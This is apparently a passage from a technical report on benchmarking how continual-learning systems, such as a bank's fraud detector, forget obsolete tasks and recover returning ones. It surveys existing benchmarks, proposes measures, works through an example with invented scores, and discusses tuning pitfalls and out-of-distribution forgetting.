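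The stream of tasks also has to be longer than the learner's memory can hold. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park at four different angles, with 500,000 steps for each. One algorithm, soft actor-critic, had a replay buffer that held a million steps. It remembered the first angle until about step 1.25 million, by which time new experience was pushing the old out of the buffer. If the test had stopped after two angles, the algorithm would have appeared not to forget.

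Finally, the test needs an oracle, a learner that knows which old tasks are finished, dormant or contradicted. The oracle should have the same network, memory and computing budget as the learners it is compared with, since otherwise a gap could reflect a bigger model. A real learner can't be expected to match the oracle every time. If two scams stop appearing in the same way and only one returns, a real learner has no basis for treating them differently, while the oracle stores one and deletes the other. The bank should therefore also compare its detector with simple rules, such as keeping everything or using a fixed window.

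### What existing benchmarks include

Several recent benchmarks have some of these features. In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026), one test assigns new random labels to the same 1,200 handwritten digits for each of 50 tasks, so every task contradicts the one before. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), by contrast, agents go through five kinds of environment and then the same five again, which tests what the paper calls "recovery under interference".

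*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) introduces PROCSTREAM-RSI, in which an AI agent repairs programs over 12 rounds. Three of the nine kinds of repair come back, one after eight rounds of other work. But the final test covers all nine, so the six that appear only once never become obsolete.

*Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 CLVision challenge, in which entrants trained on 50 successive sets of 2,000 images, with old classes reappearing at predetermined probabilities. The score was average accuracy over all classes at the end. One finalist kept a separate pair of networks for each of the 50 sets, and the score did not reward dropping any of them.

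The table compares these with three sets of experiments from earlier in the report: the scrambled digits in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the repeating streams of Halstead and colleagues, and the artificial streams of Wu and colleagues.

| Test | Do some tasks end? | Do some return? | Do answers change for the same inputs? | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
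| Random labels | Yes | No | Yes | The current task |
| Scrambled digits | Yes | Yes | No | Incoming data |
| Five environments, twice | No | Yes | No | Old tasks when they return |
| PROCSTREAM-RSI | No | Yes | No | All kinds of repair |
| CLVision 2023 | No | Yes | No | All classes, at the end |
| Halstead and colleagues | No | Yes | In some streams | Incoming data |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Incoming data |

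None of them has all three kinds of task. The streams of Wu and colleagues come closest. Three rules give conflicting labels to the same inputs and take turns for three cycles. Some of the experiments also include a learner that knows where each rule begins and ends. If one rule dropped out for good after its second turn, the stream would have everything a fair test needs. *NeuMoSync* mixes a returning task with others that never repeat, but in that experiment it reports accuracy only on the returning one. In STALE, the test of agents' memories, nothing returns.

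Forgetting is harder to score on real data. *TiC-LM* (2025) trains language models on successive crawls of the web. Replaying old pages helped with questions about mathematics, where crawls from before 2016 were the most useful. It hurt performance on questions about PyTorch, a programming library, because it gave too much weight to pages from before the library's release. The benchmark's "oracle" is a model retrained without information about which pages are out of date, and continual learners beat it on many of the tests.

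*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) notes that tests of drift detection rely almost entirely on artificial data, because real streams rarely come with a record of when they changed. Cerqueira and colleagues introduced a single known change into shuffled real data. The bank could extend their method by introducing several changes into a shuffled copy of its own records. It would remove one kind of fraud for good, remove another and later restore it, swap the labels of a third, and leave a fourth unchanged. Repeating this with random timing would prevent a learner from scoring well just because its waiting period happened to suit the timing of the changes. Shuffling also erases seasonal patterns, so this test can't reward a detector for learning them.

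### Four measures

*Towards Reversible Forgetting* proposes four measures for such a test but doesn't give formulas. They could be defined as follows.

Current performance, U, is accuracy on incoming data, the counterpart of average lifelong error.

Harmful retention is how far the learner falls behind the oracle while the oracle is keeping some old knowledge out of use:

H = average of (a*_n − a_n) over those predictions

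where a_n is 1 if the learner's prediction n is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a*_n is the oracle's result on the same case. A learner can also fall behind for other reasons, such as a poor learning rate. For contradicted tasks there is a more direct measure, the share of answers that match the old label. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) uses it on language models after updating a fact. Models updated with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights, still gave the outdated answer 9.81% of the time on one dataset. The paper's own method reduced this to 1.28%. For an agent with written notes, Poikarayil and colleagues recommend recording separately whether the search found the new note, whether it also found the old one, and which of them the model used.

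Recovery compares accuracy when a task returns with the accuracy of a learner that has to start over:

V = (a_return − a_fresh) / (a_before − a_fresh)

Here a_before is accuracy before the task disappeared. V is 1 if the learner resumes the task at that accuracy and 0 if its old knowledge gives it no advantage.

Switching cost covers the computation, storage and staff time needed to shelve and restore knowledge. Mistakes during a switch already lower U, so the bank shouldn't subtract them a second time.

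### A worked example

Suppose three detectors have already learned task A. The stream then goes through four equally long stages, A, B, C and A again, and the last is too short for a detector to relearn A fully. The scores are invented and show the percentage of incoming payments each detector gets right. We assume the oracle matches the best score in each stage.

| Detector | A | B | C | A again | Average |
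|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 80 | 70 | 68 | 80 | 74.5 |
| Forgets everything | 80 | 78 | 78 | 62 | 74.5 |
| Shelves A and restores it | 80 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |
| Oracle | 80 | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 |

The detector that keeps everything and the one that forgets everything both average 74.5. The first loses eight points in B and ten in C, so its harmful retention averages nine points over those stages, but its recovery is perfect. The second has no harmful retention, but it loses 18 points when A returns. Shelving has harmful retention of half a point and recovers (77 − 62) / (80 − 62), or 83%, of what a fresh start would lose. The averages alone wouldn't show the bank that the first detector should forget more and the second should retain more.

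If the test stopped after C, forgetting everything would score highest at 78.7, followed by shelving at 78.3 and keeping everything at 72.7. The lengths of the stages also matter. If A returned for only a quarter as long as the other stages, forgetting everything would average 77.4 and shelving 78.2, so shelving would barely be worth the overhead of switching.

Task A always comes back with the same answers in this sequence, so the test can't catch a detector that revives old knowledge whenever the inputs look familiar. A full test should also include tasks that return with their answers reversed, in an order the detector can't predict.

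### Tuning on a separate stream

Every method of forgetting has settings, such as a window length or the number of idle weeks before deletion. Tuning these settings on the test stream uses information about the future that the learner wouldn't have in practice. Suppose a scam in the test stream returns after 48 weeks, and the bank tries deleting idle tasks after 12, 26 or 52 weeks. The 52-week limit works best because it is the only one longer than the gap. But the bank could only have known that by seeing the scam return, and the same limit would fail if the next gap were 60 weeks.

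*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) warned that researchers were choosing hyperparameters using data from all tasks, although a continual learner is supposed to encounter tasks one at a time. The practice continued, and Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested how much it inflated the reported results of methods for learning new image classes. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters on one set of classes, then used the best combination on a sequence built from different classes. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to match their published performance, and the newest ones tended to do worst.

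Another option is to tune on the beginning of the stream. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes a protocol that allows repeated passes over one part of the stream for tuning but only a single pass over the rest. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) allows tuning on only a small percentage of an agent's lifetime data. Agents tuned this way generally did poorly, though several methods for preserving a network's ability to learn performed surprisingly well.

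The beginning of a stream can be misleading, as well as short, for tuning a forgetting rule. If no scam returns during the six months the bank tunes on, fast forgetting will seem harmless. The bank needs a development stream with its own endings, returns and reversals, at different times from those in the test. It could use an earlier span of several years, or payments from another country.

A test stream also stops being a fair test if researchers keep reusing it. Wu and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each test and ran each test stream once. They reported the predictions that failed, including two about streams whose rules changed partway through a stored segment. When they found that an earlier experiment had already used two supposedly fresh sets of random streams, they repeated the test on new ones and found the gain again.

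A low score may have nothing to do with forgetting. Nolle and colleagues tuned their three algorithms only on perpendicular parking, because a designer wouldn't know the later tasks. All three then struggled with parallel parking, even when they trained on nothing else. Neither longer training nor new settings fixed one of them, so the researchers had to change the reward. The bank should check that its detector can learn each task alone before blaming a low score on what the detector kept or forgot.

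### How forgetting goes wrong

| Failure | How it shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting too early | Nothing seems wrong until the task returns, then errors jump | Accuracy on the first cases of each return, before training on them |
| Holding on too long | New tasks level off below the oracle, or answers match old labels | Harmful retention, and a run without the old data |
| Flipping between states | A task keeps going in and out of use while the data stay much the same | The number of switches for each real change |
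| False alarms from input changes | The detector resets when customers travel or shop differently | Whether the old answers are still right on recent labelled cases |
| Loss of rare cases | Overall accuracy holds steady while a small group does worse | Accuracy for each group, and an average that weights the groups equally |
| Out-of-distribution forgetting | An old class passes its test after training, then fails after later tasks | A varied test set for that class, run again after every later task |

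The learner is most likely to flip between sources of knowledge when the choice makes little difference to its error. On the real streams that Wu and colleagues used, the best and second-best sources usually had almost the same error, so small fluctuations could change which one the learner relied on. When it followed only the latest batch, it fell as much as 2.3 percentage points below a learner that always used the most recent 1,000 rows. Adding a second stage that considered roughly the last ten batches cut the largest shortfall to 0.25 points.

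Iovine and colleagues distinguish false alarms from repeated alarms, which are further alarms about a change the monitor has already caught. They don't penalize repeated alarms, which is reasonable if a person reads them. But if the bank's detector resets after every alarm, a repeated alarm erases whatever it has relearned since the previous one, so the bank should count both false and repeated alarms.

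Overall accuracy can also hide errors on rare cases. One method that Wu and colleagues compared reserves part of its memory for an equal sample of every class. It averaged 82.6% accuracy on the real streams, against 83.3% for simply keeping recent rows. But it scored higher, 91.0 to 89.9, on how well the predicted probabilities separate each class from the rest, a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight. Most of that advantage came from streams with rare classes. A bank that chose between the two methods on accuracy alone would pick the one that is worse at identifying rare frauds.

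### When a small shift ruins an old class

A learner can also forget an old class because of a flaw in its original training data. In *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, Guo, Chen and Yu (2023) trained networks on the ten handwritten digits, one digit at a time. In 90% of the training images of the digit 3, they set four pixels in the bottom right corner to a faint grey. They did not change the labels or the test images.

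The table shows accuracy on unmarked 3s for a network trained with a method that restricts weight changes to protect earlier tasks.

| Training images of 3 | Just after learning 3 | After six more digits |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 99.5% | 89.3% |
| Faint mark on 90% | 92.9% | 51.9% |
| Faint mark on 90%, with a rejection class | 99.4% | 85.2% |

The mark did little damage at first, and the other digits were almost unaffected throughout. Most of the damage came later, as the network learned new digits. When a network of the same design trained on all ten digits together, the same mark had a negligible effect. Replay didn't prevent the problem. With one replay method, final accuracy on 3s was 72.2% with the mark and 90.2% without it.

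Guo and colleagues suspect that the network learns to identify a 3 by the mark, so the protection against forgetting preserves what it learned about the mark instead of the digit's shape. Training on later digits with similar shapes can then overwrite what it learned about the shape. In a version with subtler changes spread over the image, accuracy on clean 3s fell from 88.6% to 50.6% when the network learned 5, and from 37.9% to 24.8% when it learned 8. A method that gives tasks separate parameters showed no such loss on a set of colour photographs, which fits this explanation.

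The rejection class in the last row is an eleventh answer for images that show no digit. The network learned it first, from random noise, and this prevented most of the later loss. Guo and colleagues tested the remedy only on handwritten digits and call it preliminary.

Something similar could happen to a fraud detector. Suppose most fake-shop payments in one season go through the same payment processor. The detector learns the processor's code but only partly learns the real signs of the scam, and it still passes a test on that season's payments. Over months of training on other fraud, it gradually forgets those signs. When the scam returns through a different processor, the detector misses it, and the bank may conclude that the scam has changed or that the detector dropped it too early. The bank could catch this sooner by setting aside confirmed fake-shop payments from several processors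 and testing the detector on them after each major update.
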